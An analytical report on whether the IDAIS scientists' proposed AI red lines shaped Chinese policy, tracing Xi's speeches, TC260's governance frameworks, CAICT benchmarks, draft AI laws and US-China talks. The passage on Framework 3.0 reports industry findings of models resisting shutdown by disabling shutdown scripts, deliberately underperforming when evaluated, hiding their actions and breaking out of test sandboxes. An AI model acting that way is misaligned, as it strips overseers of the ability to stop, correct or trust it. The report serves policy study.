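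Xue may have been involved by another route. An anonymous ChinaTalk contributor, the only source for this claim, writes that Xue has lectured at three Politburo study sessions on emergency management, most recently in 2019. If this is correct, one of the signatories had addressed China's top leaders on this subject almost four years before the first dialogue, which would be better access than anything IDAIS has arranged. It would also be harder to tell whether the ideas passed from the dialogues to Chinese policymakers or the other way, because Xue, an expert in emergencies who signed a statement about emergency preparedness, may have brought the subject to the dialogues himself.

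In April 2025, Xi said that AI could be an "international public good" (国际公共产品). Xue was the lead author of a 2024 Chinese report that called AI safety a global public good, and ChinaTalk's contributor finds it plausible that the report influenced Xi's wording. But Xi was describing the benefits of AI for poorer countries. The contributor also notes that Xi said "international" (国际), while the report and the Venice statement said "global" (全球), and suspects that Xi was thinking more about deals between governments than about protecting humanity as a whole.

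### Did the advisers influence Xi?

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues suggested only that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership. Their evidence was the April summary and a speech in which China's ambassador to the United States compared AI to Pandora's box. Later events give the idea some support. Yao met a member of the Politburo in July, the head of a CnAISDA institution lectured in January 2026, and Xi's language about control became more explicit.

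However, Xi has not publicly called for scientific agreement on red lines or referred to AI systems that pose "existential" risks, which are the most distinctive parts of the group's own Paris text. The timing in 2025 also counts slightly against CnAISDA as a channel. If preparations for the April session began in January, as ChinaTalk's contributor supposes, they started before the association launched. Its members already knew officials by then, so the timing counts less against their influence as individuals.

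Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, offers an explanation that does not involve the advisers. She argues that while Chinese models were well behind American ones, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese companies are approaching the frontier, a dangerous system could plausibly appear in China first. This explains the timing better than the dialogues do. Chinese signatories had been warning about loss of control since October 2023, but Xi is first known to have used the term about AI in 2026, when Chinese models were much stronger.

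She also points to diplomacy. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, and China wants to lead on AI governance and sell its models abroad, so it has to show that it shares their concerns. The setting of the keynote supports this, since Xi was addressing foreign guests the day after the founding of WAICO. But diplomacy does not easily explain why he spoke of technology out of control at a closed meeting of Chinese leaders in January. He had no foreign audience there, though an editor may have added the phrase before publication. Lu also notes that he gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the keynote.

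Arcesati questions whether Xi and the scientists mean the same thing by control. In Chinese policy, "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the keynote, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that, in her reading, leaned towards a broad idea of human control, including preserving people's judgment and power. On that view, people could lose control by handing too many decisions to AI systems that follow instructions, a danger that none of the five red lines targets.

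Her doubts fit what Graylin heard in Shanghai that week. He found loss of control largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies, and he expects proposals about it to make less progress with the authorities than proposals about hackers and biological weapons. The position he described may have been about to change. According to a September headline from Concordia AI, China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

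Xi's use of 失控 is also graded "compatible". The signatories had access through Yu's institute and Yao's meetings, and their statements came early enough to have influenced his speeches. But 失控 is an everyday word for anything that gets out of hand, and he didn't link it to any forbidden behaviour that would point to Beijing or Venice. Lu's explanation could be right even if the advisers also had influence, since leaders who had just acquired powerful models of their own had more reason to listen to experts who had been warning about them for years. Xi told the January session that leaders who do not understand new technology are like blind men feeling an elephant. The party had chosen Yu to explain the technology to them, and the institute he headed had been working with some of the signatories for at least a year.

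## Safety standards, regulators' frameworks and company commitments

A warning from a professor or a Politburo lecturer restrains a company only if it becomes a test for the company's models or a duty the company must meet. In China, much of the work of turning warnings into tests and duties falls to TC260 and CAICT. TC260 is a standards committee under the CAC, the internet regulator, and CAICT is a think tank that employs two signatories of the Shanghai statement. By 2026, TC260 listed deceiving evaluators as an AI risk and CAICT was testing models for deception, but neither is known to have kept a model off the market because of deception.

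### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. The framework sorts AI risks into categories, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and advises developers, service providers and users. It is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, as Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in an interview with the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A red line in the framework would therefore have some force even without a penalty.

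TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered much of the scientists' list. It describes a risk that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The passage comes last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional views on employment and fertility, and its heading places the danger "in the future".

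The drafters warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They advised developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training and to get better at tracing how customers ultimately use their systems.

In September 2025, the second version of the framework gave loss of control more prominence. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Sheehan and Singer (2025), a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first and requires that people keep "the final decision-making authority". The drafters also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that "prevent loss of control" became one of the framework's governing principles.

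A circuit breaker resembles the immediate shutdown that the Oxford signatories wanted, but China's UN ambassador had asked for a stop button three months earlier. A circuit breaker would be hard to use on the open-weight models that many Chinese developers publish, because anyone can download a copy and run it privately. By the third version, the drafters pointed out that the developer of an open model cannot repair every copy of it.

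TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, no longer presents the danger as only a future one. It lists among the flaws of today's models that they may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and even "actively deceive evaluators" (主动欺骗评测人员) or hide their real abilities.

A box beside this passage gives examples from what the drafters call industry reports. Some models refused users' instructions to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Some recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments and intruded into real external systems to improve their scores. The drafters conclude that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt these systems and whether safety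 evaluations work, which is almost the same reasoning as that behind the fifth red line.

The table sets the five red lines beside the closest wording in each version.

| Red line | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Risk: AI may copy itself in the future | Risk: part of loss of control. Measure: circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Risk: self-improvement may outrun human foresight and control |
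| Power seeking | Risk: AI may seek power and try to seize control | Risk: part of loss of control. Measure: people keep final authority over decisions | Risk: models take permissions and resources without authorisation |
| Assisting weapon development | Risk: non-experts may design and use such weapons. Measures: exclude sensitive training data; trace end use | Risk: terrorists may learn about such weapons. Measure: exclude sensitive training data | Not confirmed |
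| Cyberattacks | Risk: people may use AI to automate attacks and design cyber weapons | Risk: criminals may train "malicious models" | Risk: agents may start and carry out attacks by themselves |
| Deception of designers or regulators | Not among the listed risks | Not among the additions that Sheehan and Singer describe | Risk: models may deceive evaluators and hide abilities |

None of these entries is a prohibition. The IDAIS signatories wrote that no system should be able to do certain things and that developers must prove theirs cannot. TC260's drafters write that systems might do these things and that companies should take precautions. If a model deceived its evaluators, its developer would have violated the fifth red line, but under TC260's framework the developer would have a risk to manage.

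The row on cyberattacks moved most clearly towards the scientists' position. The 2024 version covered people using AI to attack networks. The 2026 version also covers attacks a system carries out by itself, as the fourth red line does. It describes an agent that is given a legitimate goal, forms the intention to attack on its own and breaks into an information system to reach that goal. The drafters write that in severe cases this could cause large-scale security incidents without warning.

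The third version probably still includes weapons, since both earlier versions did. Four days before its release, Concordia AI published a brief headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" (AIxBio refers to dangers where AI meets biology). The CAC, which guided the drafting of the framework, was evidently thinking about both subjects when the new version appeared.

The 2024 version promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The third version, from 2026, adds risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). It also calls for China to study consensus-based norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Such norms would be a natural place for red lines if TC260 ever adopts them, but the document gives no examples of what a norm might forbid.

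### The warning that disappeared from a draft standard

TC260 had written about some of these dangers earlier, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document issued on 29 February 2024 for companies preparing the safety assessment of a public chatbot. Most of the document concerns training data and forbidden content, but TC260 also told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

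In May 2024, TC260 published the first draft of a national standard on the same subject. A national standard ranks above a committee's technical document, and regulators and courts are more likely to rely on it. The draft did not include the passage on long-term risks.

TC260 did not explain the omission. The drafters may have decided that the subject was too speculative for companies selling chatbots, or a ministry or company may have objected. The drafters may also have taken the danger seriously but removed the instruction to "pay attention" to it because it gives an assessor nothing to measure. The two texts show that a mention in one TC260 document does not guarantee a place in the next, more authoritative one.

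TC260 issued the technical document ten days before the Beijing dialogue began, so the five red lines cannot have been its source. The Oxford statement was already four months old, but it had not specified what a red line would forbid. When TC260 mentioned self-copying AI again in September 2024, it was returning to a subject it had raised before the Beijing dialogue.

TC260 has since moved quickly on other parts of the framework. In January 2025, four months after the framework's first version, it released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were final and in effect by that October. They expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with comparable guidance. So far, though, TC260 has moved quickly mostly on subjects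 that the CAC already regulated.

On 22 September 2025, TC260 released a guide to emergency response for AI security incidents. According to Concordia AI, the guide sets out a system for classifying, grading and responding to incidents but does not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. The Venice signatories had wanted states to prepare for AI emergencies, and the guide could have defined an emergency as a model escaping control or helping someone build a weapon.

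TC260's later work on agents comes closer. Its 90-page report on agent safety identifies 11 threats, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. The report also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene, which the newsletter interprets as a sign of some concern about loss of control. But a research report ranks below even the framework, since it is only preparation for standards that TC260 might write.

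### Who drafted the framework

The case that the scientists influenced the framework would be stronger if any of them had helped to write it, but the organisations behind it are mostly part of the CAC's network. TC260 issued the first version in its own name. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, worked on the second with research institutes and companies, according to *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025). Sheehan and Singer add that the second version's acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. For the third, a notice on Xinhua's website, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Center.

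One person from each of these last two bodies explained the new version to state media. Li Yangchun of the academy described an evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) on China National Radio's website, 央广网. Wang Zhiwei of the support centre said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Neither man is one of the Chinese signatories whose positions were compared earlier.

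TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a guide to the safe use of AI released for comment in January 2026, lists 51 individual drafters, none of whom is among the seven signatories in the earlier table. A Wang Zhiwei is listed, and his centre is one of the drafting organisations. Most of the organisations are state banks, technology companies and technical centres under ministries. CAICT and Tsinghua are not named, although the list of organisations ends with "and others". The nearest link to the dialogues is the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, which is closely tied to the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

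Part of the reason may be bureaucratic. Xue Lan's committee advises the science ministry and CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, while TC260 drafts standards under the CAC's guidance. A signatory can be well connected in Beijing and still have no part in drafting a particular standard. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that many of academics' debates seem to have limited influence on policy, and that the CAC uses the annual framework to stay influential without issuing new binding rules.

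Other scholars see the framework as more open to expert opinion. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the second version had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer think that the broad coalition behind that version makes it a useful guide to what Chinese technical experts believe. But they point out that it covers nearly thirty risks, and that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. A risk's inclusion in the framework therefore doesn't mean that it is a high priority.

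The first version's grade is "compatible". Its clause on copying and power seeking came six months after the Beijing statement, but TC260 had already written about AI that copies itself. The idea that AI might seek power was also well known from other publications, including the October 2023 paper that Yao and Xue wrote with foreign colleagues. The drafters also added self-awareness, which is in none of the five red lines. This suggests that they were drawing on a general picture of rogue AI.

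The third version's passage on deception is harder to dismiss, because deceiving evaluators is a much more specific idea than deceiving people, and two IDAIS statements had warned about it by July 2025. The passage is a "textual match" under the earlier definitions, but a weak one, because the drafters refer to industry reports. By then, developers and testers had published many cases of models that resisted shutdown or behaved differently under evaluation. An official who read those reports could have written the same passage without hearing of the dialogues.

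The warning about cyberattacks can also be explained without them, so its grade is "compatible". It came five months after the London statement, which had raised the same subject. But the drafters write that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and they cite research and tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks.

Xi is a more likely source than the scientists for one of the framework's principles. The third version calls for laws, technological monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI to always remain under human control. MIRI quotes Xi saying almost exactly this in Shanghai two months earlier. Officials drafting under the CAC had every reason to copy the general secretary's words, and any influence the scientists had on this principle would have had to come through him.

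### Company commitments and CAICT's tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments that CAICT's industry alliance had prepared. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems, and support research on the safety of advanced AI.

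These are promises about how a company will work, and the signatories did not specify a capability that would oblige them to stop. The commitments developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were stricter in this respect. Their signatories, including the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the nearest thing to a red line that a Chinese company is known to have accepted, and it came from a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments.

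Wei Kai and Hu Naying both lead groups in the alliance, so they were well placed to influence the Chinese companies' commitments. But they signed the Shanghai statement seven months after the companies made those commitments, which also have an obvious model in Seoul. The commitments are worded so generally that the grade is "compatible" at most.

The dialogues' influence is more plausible in CAICT's testing. In February 2026, CAICT introduced version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, with tests for deception and loss of control. Wei and Hu had signed the Shanghai statement, which was largely about deception, seven months earlier. This is a rare case in which signatories worked at the institution that produced the official text and had signed before it came out.

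The case is weaker on wording and on ruling out other sources. "Deception" and "loss of control" are now standard categories in tests of advanced models, and Western companies and institutes were testing for both before the Shanghai meeting. CAICT may equally have sent Wei and Hu to Shanghai because it was already planning such tests. This case is therefore also graded "compatible", though the access is closer than in any other case in technical rule-making.

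A benchmark would become a red line only if a bad enough result had consequences. A regulator could require a certain score before a model's release, or the companies could promise to withhold a model that failed. The evaluation system that Li Yangchun described, with third-party verification and official spot checks, might eventually create such consequences. But as he described it, the system does not require companies to use CAICT's benchmark or to reach a particular score on it.

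In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that the capacity for cyber offence had been curbed in Kimi, the model family of the Chinese developer Moonshot. The organisation's monitoring of advanced models suggests that companies find misuse easier to address than loss of control. Its main finding for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

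### A signatory's report for the regulator's conference

Zeng Yi, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, has a connection to the CAC that the better-known advisers apparently lack. He co-led a report for an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, the international forum that the CAC uses to promote China's views on the internet and AI. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the committee proposed a UN-centred framework for the most advanced AI.

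This is the only part of the record on technical rules that gives a signatory a role in work connected with the CAC. But China already wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance before the Oxford meeting, so the report's main proposal cannot be credited to the dialogues. An expert committee's recommendations also bind neither the CAC nor any company. The report may have mattered more by familiarising the regulator's staff with the dangers of advanced AI. If it did, that may help explain their warnings of September 2026. The grade is "compatible".

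Other official experts were less alarmed. The same issue of the newsletter covers a safety report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to happen soon. The think tank was more concerned about present misuse. It tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks.

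The government's arms control white paper carries more authority than either expert report but is even narrower. It draws attention to the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. It does not discuss how AI might help people make biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, although the first version of TC260's framework covered all of these.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the draft AI laws

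Legislation would be the strongest form a red line could take. A revision of China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a clause on AI, which Concordia AI regards mainly as a policy signal. The clause creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address specific dangers, even the use of AI for cyberattacks.

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, also says the clause contains no detailed duties, but treats it as more important. The clause raises AI governance to the level of statute, giving the government a legal basis for later regulations. A ministry that wanted to forbid the release of self-copying systems could perhaps rely on it. But the clause itself contains nothing like a red line, and its grade is "no sign".

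A separate AI law would offer more room for red lines. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, and Xi called for AI laws in his Shanghai speech, but the legislature has not published an official draft. Scholars have written their own drafts. One group released a draft in 2024, which AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists as not enacted under the title *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. An updated expert draft followed in 2025, and Concordia AI reported on further expert drafts in October 2026.

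The most relevant mechanism is licensing under the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, a proposal led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to Legal 500, the law would create a dedicated AI regulator, place special obligations on developers of foundation models, and require licences for high-risk AI activities. By refusing a licence, the regulator could keep a dangerous system off the market, which is what the Beijing signatories wanted to achieve through registration and proof of safety. But a licensing requirement alone would not settle the grounds for refusal, and the regulator could use it to block models that copy themselves or models that give politically unacceptable answers.

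The 2026 expert drafts have no more legal force than the earlier ones. Even if they included all five red lines, the prohibitions would still have to survive an official draft, comments from ministries and companies, and a vote in the legislature. TC260 dropped its warning about long-term risks at a much earlier stage, between a technical document and the first draft of a standard.

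## Talks between the United States and China

A red line in Chinese law would not bind American developers, and the IDAIS signatories wanted limits that every leading country would observe. China and the United States have held official talks on AI since May 2024, with long gaps between them. The clearest red line they have stated together is that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is not one of the five red lines in the Beijing statement. In 2026 the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. No signatory is known to belong to either delegation. Any influence the signatories had would have come through private briefings or unofficial talks, and Fu Ying has the longest record in those.

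### Fu Ying's talks with Brookings

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has held a track two dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019 with Fu's centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The dialogue is roughly four years older than IDAIS and has a different subject, since a dialogue on national security has to deal with how armed forces use AI and how a war might start by mistake.

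The two agendas have since moved closer together. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass interviewed R. David Edelman, who had by then spent seven years in a track two dialogue on AI and national security. They discussed the prospects for new government talks and the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. The IDAIS signatories had singled out the same two dangers in London that April.

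It is much harder to find out what the participants passed on to their governments, because briefings after track two meetings are normally private. Neither government is known to have credited this dialogue with a policy. The published views of scholars at Fu's centre are a partial substitute. In the days before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, two of them wrote about official talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises their proposals.

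Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, thought a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic. She recommended narrower steps: technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint exercises to rehearse an AI emergency, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried that a country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on what the two countries had already agreed about nuclear weapons.

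### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached that agreement in November 2024 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House said they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

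The commitment is clear but narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still sort satellite images, warn of an attack or recommend targets, and a leader might have only minutes to question its advice. It also gives neither country a way to check that the other complies. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control systems unrealistic. He suggests that China and the United States agree on "red lines" within those systems, and that other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, join the existing commitment.

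None of the five red lines covers an AI system launching an existing missile. The red line on weapons forbids AI from helping people design weapons of mass destruction. The Lima commitment also restricts governments, while the Beijing signatories wanted to restrict AI systems and their developers.

Fu and Xue Lan had signed the Beijing statement eight months before the agreement, so their access and the timing make influence possible. But "human control" was already standard Chinese language, and the red lines do not cover the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement is therefore graded "no sign" as evidence of IDAIS's influence. Fu's dialogue with Brookings has a somewhat stronger claim and is graded "compatible", because its participants had been discussing AI and national security for five years.

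In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, gave a different account of how AI reached the leaders' agenda. He said that the administration "pushed hard" to have Biden and Xi discuss AI safety, and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder", partly out of anger over export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also raised the subject with Wang Yi. Chinese officials eventually saw little downside in discussing it and recognised that other countries expected the two powers to lead.

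Gewirtz was talking about AI safety in general, so his account does not show who first proposed the nuclear sentence. He also has a reason to credit his own colleagues. But if he is right about the order of events, Chinese advisers did not put AI on the agenda, though they may have helped officials decide that it was safe to accept an American proposal.

Chinese officials also had their own reasons to worry about nuclear weapons. In a position paper on military AI in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS dialogue, China warned of strategic miscalculation and damage to the global strategic balance (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

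The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the CAC. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The advisers had some connection to the Chinese delegation, because Fu had been a vice foreign minister and Xue's committee advises the science ministry. The talks produced no joint statement or new rules. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips.

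### The return of official talks in 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years. According to Gewirtz, senior figures in Trump's administration openly mocked AI safety at first, so there was little for Chinese advisers to respond to. Beijing sent friendlier signals. Concordia AI reported at the time that Xi told Trump in autumn 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields.

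Some Chinese experts were asking for official talks before Washington changed its position. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the government dialogue to resume. In February, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Xue called for cooperation between the two countries at Senator Sanders's meeting in April, where Zeng Yi also spoke. Sanders was not negotiating for the administration.

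Gewirtz believes the administration changed its attitude because of Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had announced in April. The model's ability to carry out cyberattacks persuaded officials that the danger already existed. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that concern rose in both Washington and Beijing after the model's release.

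Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement did not include an agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. But Trump told Fox News that although the two sides had talked about guardrails, it was hard to put them on while competing.

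Matt Sheehan, speaking to ChinaTalk as the summit began, thought the American side was pushing the topic, though he said he had no inside information. He had heard conflicting accounts of how Chinese officials saw Mythos. Some reportedly treated it as one more cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. On both occasions, informed Americans believed that Washington had raised the topic, which weakens the case that Chinese signatories brought it into the negotiations. However, Sheehan also said that groups within China had been promoting AI safety and gaining some attention from the leadership.

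Like IDAIS, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, tried to help prepare for the official talks. Steven Kelly of the institute held preparatory talks in Shanghai and Beijing before the summit. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly describes testing frameworks and looking for common ground, with loss of control as the main subject. If that subject has reached Chinese negotiators from outside the government, it could as plausibly have come through his institute as through the dialogues.

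### The September agreements

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they started about four months after it. In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion at that month's trade consultations as the first under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

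Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the night of 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue, which would next meet by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) was written hours before the announcement, so it says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

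The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but this name is not evidence that either government has accepted the scientists' theory of superintelligence. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, while Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese announcement uses "AI" throughout.

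The commitments are modest. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, and points out that they include no enforcement or verification. The Shanghai signatories had asked for verifiable red lines. An incident channel does not require a government to promise that an event will never happen, because it is used after something has gone wrong.

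Neither president wanted to slow AI development. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That month, China's foreign ministry had dismissed American AI leaders' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". The five red lines would not require a general slowdown, but a developer would have to stop if it could not prove its next model safe. The September texts contain nothing close to such a rule.

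The incident channel resembles some of the advisers' proposals. The Venice signatories, including Xue and Fu, had asked for incident reporting and for agreements between states on emergencies. In April Xue had recommended emergency protocols, and in May Xiao had recommended a way to communicate about incidents. The obvious alternative source is the American delegation, which proposed the channel in New York. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who is not among the signatories of the first four dialogues, had also called for incident reporting and crisis communication in May. The channel is therefore graded "compatible". The advisers may have made it easier for China to accept, but there is no sign that they designed it.

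### Who negotiates, and what has happened since

Neither government is known to have published a list of its delegates. On the public evidence, Bessent and He were the senior figures in the September consultations, which would put officials who also handle tariffs in charge of the subject. The leaders may since have assigned the new dialogue to someone else. If it stays within the trade mechanism, Fu's connections at the foreign ministry and Xue's at the science ministry will be less useful than they could have been in Geneva. As a counsellor of the State Council, Xue could in principle write to a vice premier, but no such memo is publicly known.

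If the talks become technical, China might need the advisers' colleagues. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese trade officials would need help with that from people who test models. One candidate is Zhou Bowen, who attended the Shanghai dialogue and, according to Sheehan, leads a new Chinese working group on technical standards for AI safety.

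China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan, at a Brookings discussion in October, proposed a topic for such an exchange. The two sides could compare how they test for loss of control and for systems that behave differently once they recognise an evaluation. The second problem is close to the fifth red line, on deceiving designers and regulators. If it appeared on the official agenda, it would be the most distinctive overlap with IDAIS so far, though Sheehan, an American expert, has already proposed it in public. At the same event James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now and thought standards and guidelines more realistic.

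The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a leader's endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds. Sheehan says Chinese laboratories test much less for the most serious dangers than American ones do, which he thinks is partly because they already have so many other rules to comply with.

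Chinese officials kept to familiar language throughout the autumn. On 23 October, Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should keep AI under human control and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His request for rules went beyond the September agreements, but he did not say what the rules should forbid.

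Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

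Xinhua does not mention the exchange on AI that the two governments had scheduled for November. As of early December, neither government is known to have confirmed that the exchange took place or that the incident channel was working.

### The London statement and the hacking scare

The London statement of April 2026 is the IDAIS text closest to the government talks in date and subject. According to the text that Tsinghua AIR posted, its signatories asked states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and said the leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility for coordinating the response.

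The signatories argued that AI was making attacks easier for people with little skill and more destructive when experts carried them out. They asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and to build their own capacity to evaluate what models can do. They said developers should give trusted defenders early access to a powerful model, so that they have time to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. They also said countries should share warning signs of AI-enabled attacks.

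On biology, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, because someone building a dangerous virus might have to buy such material. They recommended that developers remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of models whose weights they plan to publish. They also wanted only vetted users to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities until better defences exist.

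The strictest proposal in the statement, which does not list red lines, is to set thresholds of cyber capability. When a model reached one, its developer would have to test it before deployment and, where necessary, delay its wider release. The signatories did not want to depend on voluntary promises alone, so they proposed that governments write this requirement into a "legal compact". The Chinese version keeps the word for thresholds (阈值), which does not appear in the Chinese text of CnAISDA's Paris initiative.

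A threshold of this kind is weaker than a red line. The signatories had said in Beijing that certain systems should never exist, but in London they wrote that delays would not necessarily be permanent, since developers could use the time to assess and reduce the risk. The focus had also shifted from attacks by AI systems acting alone to attacks by people using AI.

The table compares the statement with what the two governments have said about their talks.

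| London statement, April 2026 | Nearest item in the government talks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| States recognise a common threat from non-state actors | Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from them | China's May announcement gave no agenda |
| Thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release | Exchange of best practices for testing before release | No threshold, delay or legal duty |
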